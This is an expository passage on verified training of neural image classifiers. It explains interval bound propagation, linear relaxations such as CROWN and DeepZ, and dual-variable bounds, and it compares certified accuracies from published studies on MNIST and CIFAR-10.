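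Verifying a larger sample would take a long time. The teacher withstands the attack on 7,241 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and spending 1,000 seconds on each of those would take 84 days. Certifying the student on the whole test set took about three days on part of one graphics processor, while training it took about seven hours.

The student can be certified, but its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 9.46 points lower than the teacher's at 2/255 and 19.86 points lower at 8/255. The gaps in accuracy under attack were much smaller, at 4.02 and 5.30 points, and on MNIST at 0.3 the student was slightly more accurate under attack. The teacher is the better CIFAR-10 classifier for someone who cares only about known attacks. The student is preferable only if a proof of robustness is worth the extra errors on ordinary images.

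### The training loop

Methods of verified training differ in their bounds and losses, but most follow the same steps:

1. Take a batch of training examples and a perturbation set for each.
2. Use an incomplete verifier to bound how badly the network could violate the specification on each set.
3. Turn the bounds into a loss, usually combined with the ordinary loss or an adversarial one.
4. Compute the gradient of this loss with respect to the weights, update the weights, and return to step 1 with the next batch.
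5. When training ends, fix the weights and run a separate, sound verifier on the inputs that the guarantee should cover.

The bound must be differentiable, at least almost everywhere. A "proved" or "not proved" result would be useless as a training signal because a small change in the weights usually doesn't change it. A rise in the bound from −0.2 to −0.19 shows that the update moved the weights in the right direction, even though the property remains unproved.

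For a classifier, let uⱼ be an upper bound on fⱼ(x′) − fₖ(x′) over the perturbation set, where k is the correct class. The verified loss is

log(1 + Σ exp(uⱼ)),

with the sum over all classes j other than k. Cross-entropy increases with each of these differences, so replacing them by upper bounds can't make the result smaller than the worst-case loss. As with the worst-case loss, a value below log 2 guarantees a positive margin on the whole set. On the small example network, a verifier that found the exact minimum margin of 0.4 would give a verified loss of log(1 + e^(−0.4)), about 0.51. A looser bound would give a higher loss for the same network, so the gradient can lower the loss by making the network more robust or by making the bound tighter.

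Dvijotham and colleagues use a second neural network, the verifier, to compute the bound for the image classifier, called the predictor. The verifier receives the predictor's internal values and the correct label and outputs numbers called dual variables, from which a formula computes a bound on the worst violation. Each training step updates both networks on a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and a term based on the bound. This trains the verifier to tighten the bound and the predictor to be accurate and easy to verify.

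Mistakes by a learned verifier cannot lead to a false proof, because the formula gives a valid bound for any dual variables. A poorly trained verifier network only makes the bounds loose. Using a learned verifier is also faster than earlier methods, which had to solve an optimisation problem for every training example.

### What the final check adds

Training alone does not certify a network, even when the verified loss is very low. The bounds computed during training apply to the weights at that step, and the next update changes them. They also cover only the perturbation sets of training images, while users care about other images. The loss is also an average, so it can be low even when some examples remain unverified.

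Another reason to verify a network after training is that many of the best current methods train on an estimate of the worst-case loss that is not guaranteed to be an upper bound. Mao and colleagues explain that training on these estimates works better in practice than training on guaranteed bounds. The student in the comparison above was trained this way, so its training loss could be low while the network was still vulnerable. Its certified accuracy of 65.08% therefore comes entirely from the check after training.

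That check starts by discarding test images that the student misclassifies. AutoAttack then tries to find adversarial perturbations of the rest. If it finds none for an image, up to four verifiers run in order of increasing strength, from interval bounds to the complete version of α,β-CROWN. Each runs only if the one before it failed to find a proof. The branch-and-bound stage has a limit of 400 seconds, and no image gets more than 1,000 seconds in total. An image counts as certified only if one of the verifiers proves it robust.

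Certified accuracy therefore depends on the verifier and its time limit as well as on the network. A stronger verifier can raise the figure without changing the weights. Mao and colleagues criticise earlier papers for comparing training methods by figures obtained with different verifiers and computational budgets, which can make a method look better than it is. When choosing settings, Kaulen and colleagues used a fast incomplete verifier because complete verification of every configuration would have taken too much computation. They used a complete verifier only for the final results.

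Some tools in this area don't provide proofs. SobolBox, another entry in VNN-COMP 2026, samples many inputs and refines the most extreme outputs it finds. Its developer describes its "property holds" verdicts as high-confidence but unsound, because the true outputs may go beyond the sampled range. Such a verdict can't support a certified accuracy, however the network was trained.

### Points, regions and all inputs

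Certified accuracy is a count of separate guarantees. The CIFAR-10 student has about 6,500 proofs, each covering one test image and all changes to it of up to 2/255 per pixel. Other images have no guarantee. If new images come from the same distribution, about 65% of them should also be certifiable, but that is a statistical estimate from the test set.

A user can run the verifier on a new image as it arrives. Since the correct label is unknown, a proof shows only that the network gives the same answer for every permitted change to the image. If the network mistakes a cat for a dog, the verifier may still prove that it would make the same mistake for every permitted change.

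A guarantee for a region of inputs can be stated without a test image. Katz and colleagues proved that some of the ACAS Xu networks always report "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away. They also proved that this report never appears if the other aircraft is close and on a collision course. These proofs cover every combination of inputs in the stated ranges. Collins Aerospace contributed specifications to VNN-COMP for networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft components. Its robustness properties apply around individual sensor readings, while its "if-then" properties require the estimate to stay within set limits for whole ranges of readings. Some methods, mostly applied to controllers, train directly for region-wide properties.

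No useful classifier can be robust at every possible input. If it labels one image a cat and another a dog, the label must change somewhere on the straight line between them. The classifier is not robust at an image right beside that change, however small ε is. Researchers therefore report the percentage of test points at which a classifier is robust.

Other specifications, such as monotonicity over pairs of inputs, can hold for all permitted inputs. For example, some VNN-COMP networks estimate how many records a database query will return, and a broader query must never get a lower estimate. Some architectures also limit how fast their scores can change at any input, but certifying a particular image still requires a large enough margin at that image.

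## Training with interval bounds

The training loop described above needs a bound that is quick enough to compute for every example in every batch. Interval bound propagation (IBP) provides one by computing a lower and an upper bound for every neuron, layer by layer. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2021) credits Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2018) with being the first to train a network on interval bounds. Later that year, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues changed the loss and the training schedule in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018). On most of the benchmarks they tried, their networks had higher certified accuracy than networks trained with more precise bounds.

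### How intervals pass through a layer

Each neuron's interval has a centre μ and a radius r, so the neuron's value lies between μ − r and μ + r. At the input, the centres are the pixel values of the original image and every radius is ε.

An affine layer computes Wz + b, where W holds the weights and b the biases. Convolutions also have this form. The layer's output intervals have

centre Wμ + b and radius |W|r,

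where |W| is W with every minus sign removed. For a single neuron, moving input i by at most rᵢ changes the weighted sum by at most |wᵢ|·rᵢ. In the worst case all these changes push the sum in the same direction, so they add up.

An activation function that never decreases, such as ReLU, maps the lower end of an interval to the lower end of the new interval and the upper end to the upper end. For example, ReLU turns [−1, 2] into [0, 2].

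These rules are sound. The first set of intervals contains every permitted input, and if the intervals entering a layer contain all of its possible inputs, the intervals leaving it contain all of its possible outputs. The last intervals therefore contain every output that the network can produce on the perturbation set, though they usually also contain some that it can't produce.

Each affine layer requires two matrix products, one for the centres and one for the radii, so computing the bounds takes about as much work as two forward passes. Gowal and colleagues timed one pass through the MNIST training set for a small network. Ordinary training took 1.5 seconds, interval training 3.5 seconds, and adversarial training with seven PGD steps 8.5 seconds. Another method of verified training, which used tighter bounds based on linear relaxations, took two minutes.

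### From intervals to a verified loss

The verified loss from the previous section needs an upper bound uⱼ on how far each wrong class j can score above the correct class k. Subtracting the interval lower bound on fₖ from the interval upper bound on fⱼ gives uⱼ. Putting these bounds into cross-entropy gives a loss that is never below the worst-case loss.

The verified loss is the ordinary cross-entropy computed with the correct class at its lowest possible score and every other class at its highest. Usually no single input produces all of these scores, so the verified loss is higher than the worst-case loss.

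Gowal and colleagues remove some of this excess by merging the last layer with the specification. Suppose a hidden neuron h lies between 1 and 2, the correct class scores 2h and another class scores h. Bounding the scores separately gives an upper bound of 2 for the wrong class and a lower bound of 2 for the correct one, so u is 0, which proves nothing. Subtracting the formulas first gives h − 2h = −h, which is at most −1. For a small MNIST network at ε = 0.4, this step and using cross-entropy instead of another loss together lowered the verified error by 5.15 percentage points, with smaller gains for larger networks.

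### Intervals on the small example network

The small network from the first section computes

m(x) = max(0, x1 + t·x2) + max(0, x1 − t·x2) − 1,

with nominal input (1, 0) and a radius of 0.3. With t = 1, the first hidden neuron receives x1 + x2. Its centre is 1 and its radius is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, so its value lies between 0.4 and 1.6. The second neuron receives x1 − x2 and has the same interval, because |W| drops the minus sign. Both intervals are positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged. The lower bound on m is 0.4 + 0.4 − 1 = −0.2, which proves nothing, although the true minimum is 0.4.

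The bound is too low because the two neurons can't both be at their minimum at once. The first reaches 0.4 only when x2 is −0.3, and the second only when x2 is 0.3. In the formula for m, x2 cancels. But the intervals after the first layer are two separate ranges, with no information that both neurons depend on the same x2.

For smaller positive values of t, each hidden neuron is at least 0.7 − 0.3t, so the bound on m is 0.4 − 0.6t. At t = 0.5 the bound is +0.1, so the network is provably robust on the square. Yet m equals 2·x1 − 1 everywhere in the square for both values of t, so only the bound has changed.

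The derivative of the bound with respect to t is −0.6, so gradient descent on the verified loss lowers t. The loss falls from 0.80 at t = 1 to 0.64 at t = 0.5. It drops below log 2 when t falls below 2/3, where the bound becomes positive. Neither ordinary nor adversarial training would change t on this example, because m doesn't depend on t at any point of the square. The gradient with respect to t is therefore zero whichever point an attack selects.

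Outside the square, t does matter. Suppose there is a second training example of the same class at (0, 2), also with radius 0.3. At t = 1 the network is robust at both examples, and the lowest margin around each is 0.4. For the second example, the first hidden neuron is at least 1.7t − 0.3 and the second may be 0, so an interval proof requires 1.7t − 1.3 to be positive. This requires t above 0.76, whereas the first example requires t below 0.67. If t is the only weight that can change, interval bounds cannot prove robustness at both examples, even though the network is robust at both when t = 1.

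### Schedules, and what goes wrong without them

Training on the verified loss at the full radius from the start fails. On MNIST at ε = 0.4, Gowal and colleagues found that no network trained this way got above 11.35% accuracy. A network that labels every digit a 1 would get the same accuracy, because 1,135 of the 10,000 test images are ones.

In an untrained network, the intervals can widen with every layer, which makes the uⱼ very large and the loss huge. Such a collapse is an easy way to reduce it. If the weights shrink until all ten classes get the same score on every input, the intervals have zero width and the loss is only log 10, about 2.3.

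The usual recipe avoids this by introducing the perturbations slowly:

1. Train briefly with the ordinary loss, which is the same as setting ε = 0.
2. Raise ε gradually to its final value.
3. Over the same period, lower κ from 1 in the combined loss κ·(ordinary loss) + (1 − κ)·(verified loss).
4. Continue training with ε and κ at their final values.

Gowal and colleagues tried final values of 0 and 0.5 for κ and kept whichever worked better. They often trained with a larger radius than they tested with, for example 0.4 instead of 0.3 on MNIST, because it made robustness generalize better to new images. On CIFAR-10 they trained for 3,200 epochs and raised ε over half of the training steps. Gradually raising ε is still standard, but Kaulen and colleagues note that later work considered the gradual change in κ unnecessary.

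Shi and colleagues explain why the increase had to be so slow. In a newly initialised ReLU network, the average interval width grows from one layer to the next by a factor of

(n/2)·E|w|,

where n is the number of inputs to each neuron and E|w| is the average absolute value of the weights. The n inputs all add to the width, and on average the ReLU removes half of it. With Xavier initialisation, a common default, the factor is √n/4. That is 6 for a layer with 576 inputs per neuron and 45 for one with 32,768.

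Positive and negative terms largely cancel in a weighted sum, so ordinary signals do not grow like this. Standard initialisations rely on that cancellation and make the weights proportional to 1/√n. Interval radii are never negative, so nothing cancels and the weights have to be proportional to 1/n. Shi and colleagues draw them from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation √(2π)/n, which makes E|w| equal to 2/n and the growth factor exactly 1.

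The other problem they identify is that interval training switches off too many neurons. If a ReLU's input is at most zero on the whole perturbation set, its output is 0 and its output interval has no width. Switching neurons off is therefore an easy way to tighten the bounds, but a neuron that is always off contributes nothing to classification and passes no gradient back.

Shi and colleagues' main remedy is batch normalisation after every layer, whereas earlier work had used it in only some layers. It shifts and rescales each neuron's values using the mean and variance over the current batch, which keeps more neurons active. They also add two penalties while ε is rising. One applies when the average interval width in a layer becomes too large compared with the width at the input. The other applies when active and inactive neurons contribute very unequally to a layer's mean and variance.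 The weight of both penalties falls to zero as ε reaches its final value.

They tested the parts separately on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 160 passes through the training set:

| Changes to interval training | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.92% | 30.57% |
| Batch normalisation in every layer | 46.20% | 32.99% |
| The same, plus the new initialisation | 45.41% | 32.37% |
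| The same, plus both penalties | 48.28% | 34.42% |

The initialisation did not help on its own in this test. Shi and colleagues suggest that smaller weights also reduce the variation in the network's outputs, which may hinder early training, while ε is still small. With both penalties, however, removing the initialisation lowered certified accuracy by 0.76 points. Shi and colleagues also report that the initialisation matters more in deeper networks, where widths multiply over more layers.

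In practice, the work of Shi and colleagues mainly made training faster. They estimate that training takes about 2.6 hours on one graphics processor, compared with about 45 processor-hours for the schedule of Gowal and colleagues on a slightly different network. Kaulen and colleagues write that all state-of-the-art methods now use the regularisation from Shi and colleagues.

### The results of 2018

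Gowal and colleagues checked their finished networks with an exact solver, allowing ten minutes per image. If the solver ran out of time, they tried a relaxation, and if that also failed, they counted the image as not robust. The table shows accuracies calculated from their error rates. SVHN is a dataset of house-number photographs.

| Dataset and radius | Clean accuracy | Certified by intervals alone | Certified by the solver | Best earlier certified accuracy |
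|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.94% | 97.08% | 97.77% | 96.33% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.34% | 91.79% | 91.95% | 80.68% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | 85.18% | 60.65% | 62.40% | 62.44% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 70.16% | 44.12% | 50.02% | 53.89% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 49.49% | 31.56% | 32.04% | 21.78% |

In most rows, interval bounds alone certify almost as many images as the solver. These bounds are usually very loose on an arbitrary network, so training must have changed these networks to make them nearly sufficient. The exception is CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where the solver adds 5.9 points and an earlier method with tighter bounds still did better. Gowal and colleagues suggest that tighter bounds give better feedback when the radius is small.

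The improvement at 8/255 is large, but Dvijotham and colleagues had already certified 26.67% with their learned verifier, though at the slightly smaller radius of 7.65/255. Shi and colleagues also note, citing other researchers, that the training behind the interval result included some adversarial training.

Interval training greatly reduced clean accuracy. In the same comparison, an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network classified 83.34% of unmodified images correctly, compared with 49.49% for the interval-trained network at 8/255. On ImageNet, reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, ordinary training gave a clean accuracy of 51.16%, while interval training at a radius of 1/255 gave a clean accuracy of 15.96% and a certified accuracy of 6.13%. Gowal and colleagues still believed this was the first ImageNet network with a meaningful guarantee, since random guessing among a thousand classes would be right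 0.1% of the time.

On CIFAR-10, the later distilled student from the previous section improves on these certified accuracies by about 15 percentage points at 2/255 but by less than 4 at 8/255.

### What interval training does to the weights

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) measures how well a network suits interval bounds by dividing the width of the smallest box that contains all the outputs by the width of the interval bounds. This ratio, called tightness, is 1 if the bounds are exact and close to 0 if they are far too wide. On the small example network with t = 1, m actually ranges from 0.4 to 1.6, but the interval bounds are −0.2 and 2.2, so the tightness is 0.5. For smaller positive t, the tightness is 1/(1 + t), so it rises towards 1 as training lowers t.

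The general rule is easiest to see in a network of two affine layers without ReLUs. An input can affect an output through every hidden neuron, and the effect through each one is the product of two weights. The exact range depends on |W₂W₁|, in which effects of opposite sign cancel, but interval bounds depend on |W₂||W₁|, in which they can't. The interval bounds are therefore exact for every input box only if no input has a positive effect on an output through one neuron and a negative effect on it through another. In the small network, x2 affects m by +t through one neuron and by −t through the other, so only t = 0 satisfies the rule.

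This rule severely limits what a network can compute. Mao and colleagues show that if none of the weights involved is zero, the signs of three entries in any two-by-two block of W₂W₁ determine the sign of the fourth. Any two outputs must therefore respond in the same direction to every input, or in opposite directions to every input. For example, if brightening one pixel raises the scores of two classes, brightening any other pixel must raise both or lower both. With ten inputs and ten outputs, only 19 of the 100 signs can be chosen freely.

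One way to avoid this restriction is to set weights to zero. Gowal and colleagues found that the first-layer filters of their interval-trained networks were extremely sparse, and concluded that the training strongly limits a network's capacity. Other robust training methods in their comparison also produced sparse filters, though, so intervals can't be the only cause.

Untrained networks are far from satisfying the rule. For two affine layers with random weights and 500 hidden neurons, the ratio of the expected exact width to the expected interval width is about 0.056, so the intervals are about 18 times too wide. The ratio is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of hidden neurons and falls exponentially with depth. Mao and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the gradients, reducing the extra loss caused by perturbations increases tightness in networks without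 ReLUs.

For ReLU networks they measured tightness on very small boxes around actual images, where no neuron switches on or off. On a four-layer CIFAR-10 network they found:

| Training method and radius | Clean accuracy | Tightness | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 2/255 | 81.2% | 0.001 | not reported |
| Intervals, 2/255 | 63.0% | 0.803 | 51.3% |
| PGD, 8/255 | 69.3% | 0.007 | not reported |
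| Intervals, 8/255 | 42.2% | 0.977 | 31.0% |

At 8/255, the intervals are only about 2% wider than necessary for the interval-trained network, but more than 100 times too wide for the adversarially trained one. This is consistent with the previous section, where verifiers failed on adversarially trained teachers, although those verifiers also used much tighter bounds than intervals.

Widening a network can make up for some of the lost capacity, but adding layers is less useful. Mao and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks of 3 to 13 layers with interval bounds at a perturbation radius of 2/255. The share of training images that interval bounds could certify rose with depth up to seven layers, then fell. Widening a seven-layer network, up to 16 times the usual width, kept increasing that share, but by smaller and smaller amounts. The gains on test images were small, with doubled width raising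 certified accuracy from 55.85% to 56.18% at 2/255. Mao and colleagues write that greater width helped in every setting, but in their results for interval training at 8/255, certified accuracy fell slightly, from 34.17% to 33.98%.

High tightness makes a network easy to certify, but robustness doesn't require it. SABR, a later method that propagates only a small box chosen by an attack, reached a tightness of 0.182 on the same four-layer network at 2/255. A stronger verifier still certified 57.7% of the test images, 6.4 points more than with interval training, and clean accuracy was 12.6 points higher. So at small radii, pure interval training restricts the weights more than certification requires. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* cites this unnecessary restriction as a reason current methods combine interval bounds with attacks.

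## Tighter bounds and why they often train worse

Interval bounds don't account for the fact that two neurons may depend on the same input, so they give the small example network a lowest margin of −0.2 instead of 0.4 when t = 1. Linear relaxation keeps some of this dependence by bounding each neuron with linear functions of the previous layer. A relaxation is a simpler, larger set that contains every value the network can produce. On a given network, linear relaxation usually certifies far more images than interval bounds do, but training with it often produces a worse network.

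### Straight lines around a ReLU

Affine layers are already linear, so only the ReLUs need approximating. Suppose a ReLU's input z lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, the output is always z, and if u is at most 0, the output is always 0. Both cases are exact. If l is negative and u is positive, the graph has a kink inside the interval, and the lowest valid upper line joins its two end points:

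max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

For the interval [−1, 2] this line is 2(z + 1)/3. It is exact at both ends, and its largest error is 2/3, at z = 0.

Any line λz with a slope λ between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound. The area between the upper and lower lines is 3 when λ is 0, 1.5 when λ is 1, and 2 when λ is 2/3, which makes the lines parallel. The rectangle that interval bounds use has an area of 6.

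*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) compares the relaxations in common use. DeepZ uses a lower line parallel to the upper one. CROWN, also known as DeepPoly, uses a lower line with slope 1 if u is larger than −l and slope 0 otherwise, which always gives the smaller of the two slopes' areas.

A verifier turns these lines into a bound on the margin by substituting backwards:

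1. Write the margin as a linear function of the last hidden layer.
2. Replace each ReLU with its lower line if its coefficient is positive and with its upper line if its coefficient is negative.
3. Replace each ReLU's input with its formula in terms of the layer before, and collect terms.
4. Repeat until only the network's inputs remain, then give each input its worst permitted value.

On the small network with t = 1, both ReLUs are always on, so the substitution gives (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) − 1 = 2·x1 − 1. Now x2 cancels, and the bound is the exact minimum, 0.4. The bound at the second training example from the previous section, (0, 2), is also the exact minimum, 0.4, because one ReLU is always on and the other always off. Linear bounds therefore prove robustness at both examples with t = 1, which interval bounds could not do for any t.

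The bounds are no longer exact when kinks fall inside the intervals. If the nominal input moves to (0, 0) and each coordinate can vary by 1, the sum of the two ReLUs lies between 0 and 2. Jovanović and colleagues get bounds of −1 to 3 for this case with DeepZ, while intervals give 0 to 4. DeepZ has the better upper bound but the worse lower bound. So "tighter" mostly describes which relaxation certifies more images in experiments, and only a few pairs of relaxations have a strict order.

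Linear bounds also take more computation. The lines for each ReLU depend on its l and u, so CROWN has to repeat the backward substitution for every hidden layer. The amount of computation grows with the square of the network's depth.

### Bounds from dual variables

Duality also leads to similar bounds. Dvijotham and colleagues start from the search for the worst input, in which each neuron's value must match the one computed from the previous layer. They relax the search by letting each neuron take any value in its interval and adding a penalty for each mismatch. The weight on each penalty is a dual variable, which can be any number.

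In the small network, let z1 and z2 be the two hidden values, which should equal x1 + x2 and x1 − x2. If both have the same dual variable λ, the relaxed search minimises

z1 + z2 − 1 + λ(x1 + x2 − z1) + λ(x1 − x2 − z2),

where z1 and z2 can each be anything from 0.4 to 1.6. This simplifies to (1 − λ)(z1 + z2) + 2λ·x1 − 1, and its minimum depends on λ:

| λ | Lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 |
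| 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.4 |
| 2 | −1.4 |

Setting λ to 0 gives the interval bound, and setting it to 1 gives the exact answer. Even the last value, though useless, is a true lower bound. When the network runs on a permitted input, every mismatch is zero, so λ does not affect the margin. The relaxed search therefore includes every real run with its true margin, along with combinations of values that no run produces, so its minimum cannot be higher than the true minimum.

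Dvijotham and colleagues describe two methods, both published in 2018, that train networks on bounds derived from convex optimisation. Wong and Kolter's method handles networks with piecewise linear activations such as ReLU. It solves a dual problem for every training example, with the computation arranged like ordinary backpropagation. The bound is valid only if the dual variables satisfy certain constraints. According to Jovanović and colleagues, the resulting bounds are equivalent to DeepZ's.

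Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang avoid repeating the work for each example by using a single bound that holds for all training examples. But their method works only for networks with one hidden layer, and for each pair of classes it requires solving a semidefinite program, a computationally demanding kind of optimisation over matrices.

### A second network that predicts the dual variables

Predictor-verifier training, introduced earlier, uses a second neural network to supply the dual variables. A bad prediction only loosens the bound, as λ = 2 did above. The approach saves time because the dual problems for different images have much in common, so one network can learn to solve them approximately. This spreads the computation needed for verification over the whole training set.

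Dvijotham and colleagues tried three designs for this verifier network. The simplest always outputs zeros, which is equivalent to using interval bounds. The "direct" design predicts each layer's dual variables from that layer's values and the correct label. The "backward-forward" design first carries information from the output back to the input, then computes the dual variables on a forward pass. The better of the two learned designs raised certified accuracy over the all-zeros design by 0.6 percentage points on MNIST, 4.4 on SVHN and 1.4 on CIFAR-10.

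The method also certified more test images than Wong and Kolter's. It certified 95.56% on MNIST at a radius of 0.1, up from their 94.18%, and 62.44% on SVHN at a radius of 0.01, up from their 59.33%. It matched their MNIST result in six minutes, while theirs had taken five hours on a slightly slower graphics processor.

These results suggested that training with tighter bounds works better. But later in 2018, Gowal and colleagues almost matched the SVHN figure using plain interval bounds and a careful training schedule, and did much better on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

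### CROWN-IBP

CROWN-IBP (Zhang et al., 2020) combines the two kinds of bound. It computes intervals for all the hidden neurons and then makes a single backward substitution from the output to the input. The amount of computation is therefore proportional to depth, as with intervals alone. On the small network the result is still exact, because the intervals are tight enough to show that both ReLUs are always on.

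Kaulen and colleagues explain that the original method also changes its bound during training. As ε rises, the weight in the loss moves from the CROWN-IBP bound to the plain interval bound, so the final stage uses only the interval bound. Jovanović and colleagues left out this switch to study the CROWN-IBP bound itself.

### Better bounds, fewer certified images

Jovanović and colleagues trained the same small convolutional network on MNIST at ε = 0.3 with five relaxations, and certified each network with the relaxation used to train it. To compare the tightness of the relaxations, they also applied all five to one ordinarily trained network and measured the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. This area is the precision score in the table, and a higher score means tighter bounds.

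| Relaxation | Precision score | Certified accuracy after training | Continuous | Low sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8% | yes | yes |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | no | yes |
| CROWN-IBP, without the switch | 2.15 | 75.4% | no | no |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% | yes | no |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | no | no |

Intervals, the loosest bounds, gave the best network. They also did best in four of the other five combinations of dataset and architecture. The exception was a fully connected network on FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, where CROWN-IBP certified 41.1% and intervals 40.4%.

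hBox shows that a tighter bound can train worse purely because it is harder to optimise. It uses the same bounds as interval propagation for ReLUs whose input interval contains the kink, and treats all other ReLUs exactly, so on any network it certifies every image that interval propagation certifies. If hBox training had found the weights that interval training found, it would have certified at least 86.8%. It certified 83.7%, so better weights existed and gradient descent did not find them. This argument does not carry over to CROWN, whose bounds are tighter than interval bounds in some cases and looser in others.

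### Jumps and complicated loss surfaces

Jovanović and colleagues attribute the difficulty to two properties, recorded in the last two columns of the table. The first is continuity, which CROWN lacks because its rule for choosing the lower line can make its bound jump when a weight changes slightly. Consider the output max(0, x + w) + 1, where x ranges from −1 to 1 and w is a trainable weight. Its true minimum is 1 for every w between −1 and 1. When w is 0 or slightly below, CROWN uses the flat lower line and gives the correct minimum, 1. When w is slightly above 0, it uses a line of slope 1 and the bound becomes w. Raising w from 0 to 0.01 therefore lowers the bound from 1 to 0.01.

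Gradients do not reflect such a jump. Suppose this bound were the loss and training started at w = 0.5. Gradient descent would reduce w until it reached 0, where the loss would jump to 1 and the gradient would vanish. hBox has similar jumps where a ReLU becomes always on. DeepZ has none, because the slope of its lines moves smoothly to 0 or 1 as the kink leaves the interval.

The second property, sensitivity, describes how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. If the first-layer weights shift by δ in a fixed direction, interval bounds are piecewise linear in δ. In DeepZ and CROWN, each slope u/(u − l) is a ratio of quantities that depend on δ, and the next layer's slopes are ratios that depend on these slopes. With two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the final bound can, in the worst case, be a ratio of polynomials of degree up to 60,000. Such functions can have many poor local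 optima where gradient descent stops.

A table with five rows is consistent with many explanations, and Jovanović and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot measure how much each property contributes. Their best evidence on continuity is an experiment with deliberately loosened interval bounds. One version widened every interval by a fixed amount on each side before each ReLU. The other widened it by an amount that jumped as the weights changed but never exceeded the fixed one. This second version was strictly tighter, and a setting controlled how often the amount jumped.

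With a widening of 2, the continuous version certified 73.4% of the MNIST test images. The version with the fewest jumps certified more, 78.3%, because it was tighter. As the jumps became more frequent, certified accuracy fell to 75.6%, 68.0%, 24.9% and then 11.3%, which is what a collapsed network scores. With a widening of 0.01, all versions were within one percentage point of each other. So frequent, large jumps can ruin training, but a few can be worth accepting for a tighter bound.

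The evidence on sensitivity is less direct. In one example, gradient ascent on DeepZ's bound got stuck at a low value, while ascent on the interval bound reached a higher one, even though DeepZ was tighter at every point. Jovanović and colleagues also tried to fix the existing relaxations, but improving one property usually made another worse, and no modified version beat intervals.

### Smoothing the loss

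If jumps and local optima in the loss are why tighter bounds train worse, removing them should let tighter bounds outperform looser ones. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* by replacing the loss at the current weights with its average over many copies of those weights, each with a little Gaussian noise added. Averaging turns a jump into a ramp and makes local minima shallower. Too much noise flattens the loss so much that the good minima disappear too.

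The average takes too much computation to calculate exactly, so they estimated it in two ways. The first, PGPE, evaluates the loss at pairs of opposite perturbations and infers a direction from the differences, without computing gradients. Some PGPE runs took more than a week on eight GPUs. The table shows certified accuracy for a very small convolutional network. A complete verifier checked every network, so the results cannot merely reflect the relaxation used for the final check.

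| Dataset and radius | Intervals, ordinary gradient | CROWN, ordinary gradient | Intervals, smoothed | CROWN, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23% | 90.04% | 87.02% | 91.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23% | 66.69% | 74.00% | 74.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69% | 36.72% | 34.09% | 38.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72% | 22.97% | 21.75% | 22.19% |

With ordinary gradients, interval training does better than CROWN in all four settings, though by only about one point at the smaller radii, while with smoothing CROWN does better in all four. The explanation predicts this reversal, but part of it comes from smoothing making the interval networks worse, by three to four points each. Interval training with ordinary gradients is still the best of the four options at the larger radii, and on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 smoothing lowered CROWN's result too. Smoothing is also not the only difference between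 the runs, because only the smoothed ones started from adversarially trained networks.

The clearest support comes from an even smaller MNIST network, with about 1,100 weights, at a radius of 0.1. Smoothing raised CROWN's certified accuracy from 68.47% to 85.00%, while ordinary interval training reached 82.46%. α-CROWN, a still tighter relaxation that optimises the slopes of the lower lines, reached 85.15%.

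The second estimate averages the gradients at two perturbed copies of the weights. It only doubles the computation needed for training, but it isn't guaranteed to follow the smoothed loss across a jump. With this estimate, Balauca and colleagues could train a larger, five-layer network on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255. They certified 45.36% of the test images after training with intervals, 53.16% with CROWN and ordinary gradients, and 54.91% with smoothed CROWN. So at this radius, the tighter bound trained this network better than intervals did even without smoothing, which added less than two points.

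### Small and large perturbations

Jovanović and colleagues used only large radii in their experiments, 0.3 on MNIST and FashionMNIST and 8/255 on the other datasets. Much of the disagreement between studies disappears when small and large radii are considered separately.

Kaulen and colleagues tuned CROWN-IBP and interval training with the same search procedure and budget. The configurations they list with the highest certified accuracy are:

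| CIFAR-10 radius | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Intervals | 69.18% | 55.99% |
| 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 76.33% | 60.94% |
| 8/255 | Intervals | 50.98% | 35.35% |
| 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 52.47% | 34.41% |

CROWN-IBP is clearly better on both measures at the small radius, but the methods are close at the large one. Kaulen and colleagues found that the weight on the tighter bound at the end of training should be high at a radius of 2/255 and close to zero at 8/255. The original recipe always ended with a weight of zero, so it dropped the tighter bound even where it was useful.

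Kaulen and colleagues chose these settings using the test images, a common practice in the field that they criticise. It inflates the figures for both methods, so the one-point difference at 8/255 means little. A five-point lead is harder to attribute to this choice of settings. CROWN-IBP therefore remains competitive, although newer methods that add attacks to the loss do better at 2/255.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* nonetheless states that training with tighter relaxations consistently works worse than training with intervals. This claim is too strong for small radii, but it describes the results reasonably well at large radii, where smoothing has not closed the gap. On the five-layer network at radius 8/255, smoothed CROWN certified 25.25% of the CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 29.12% for intervals.

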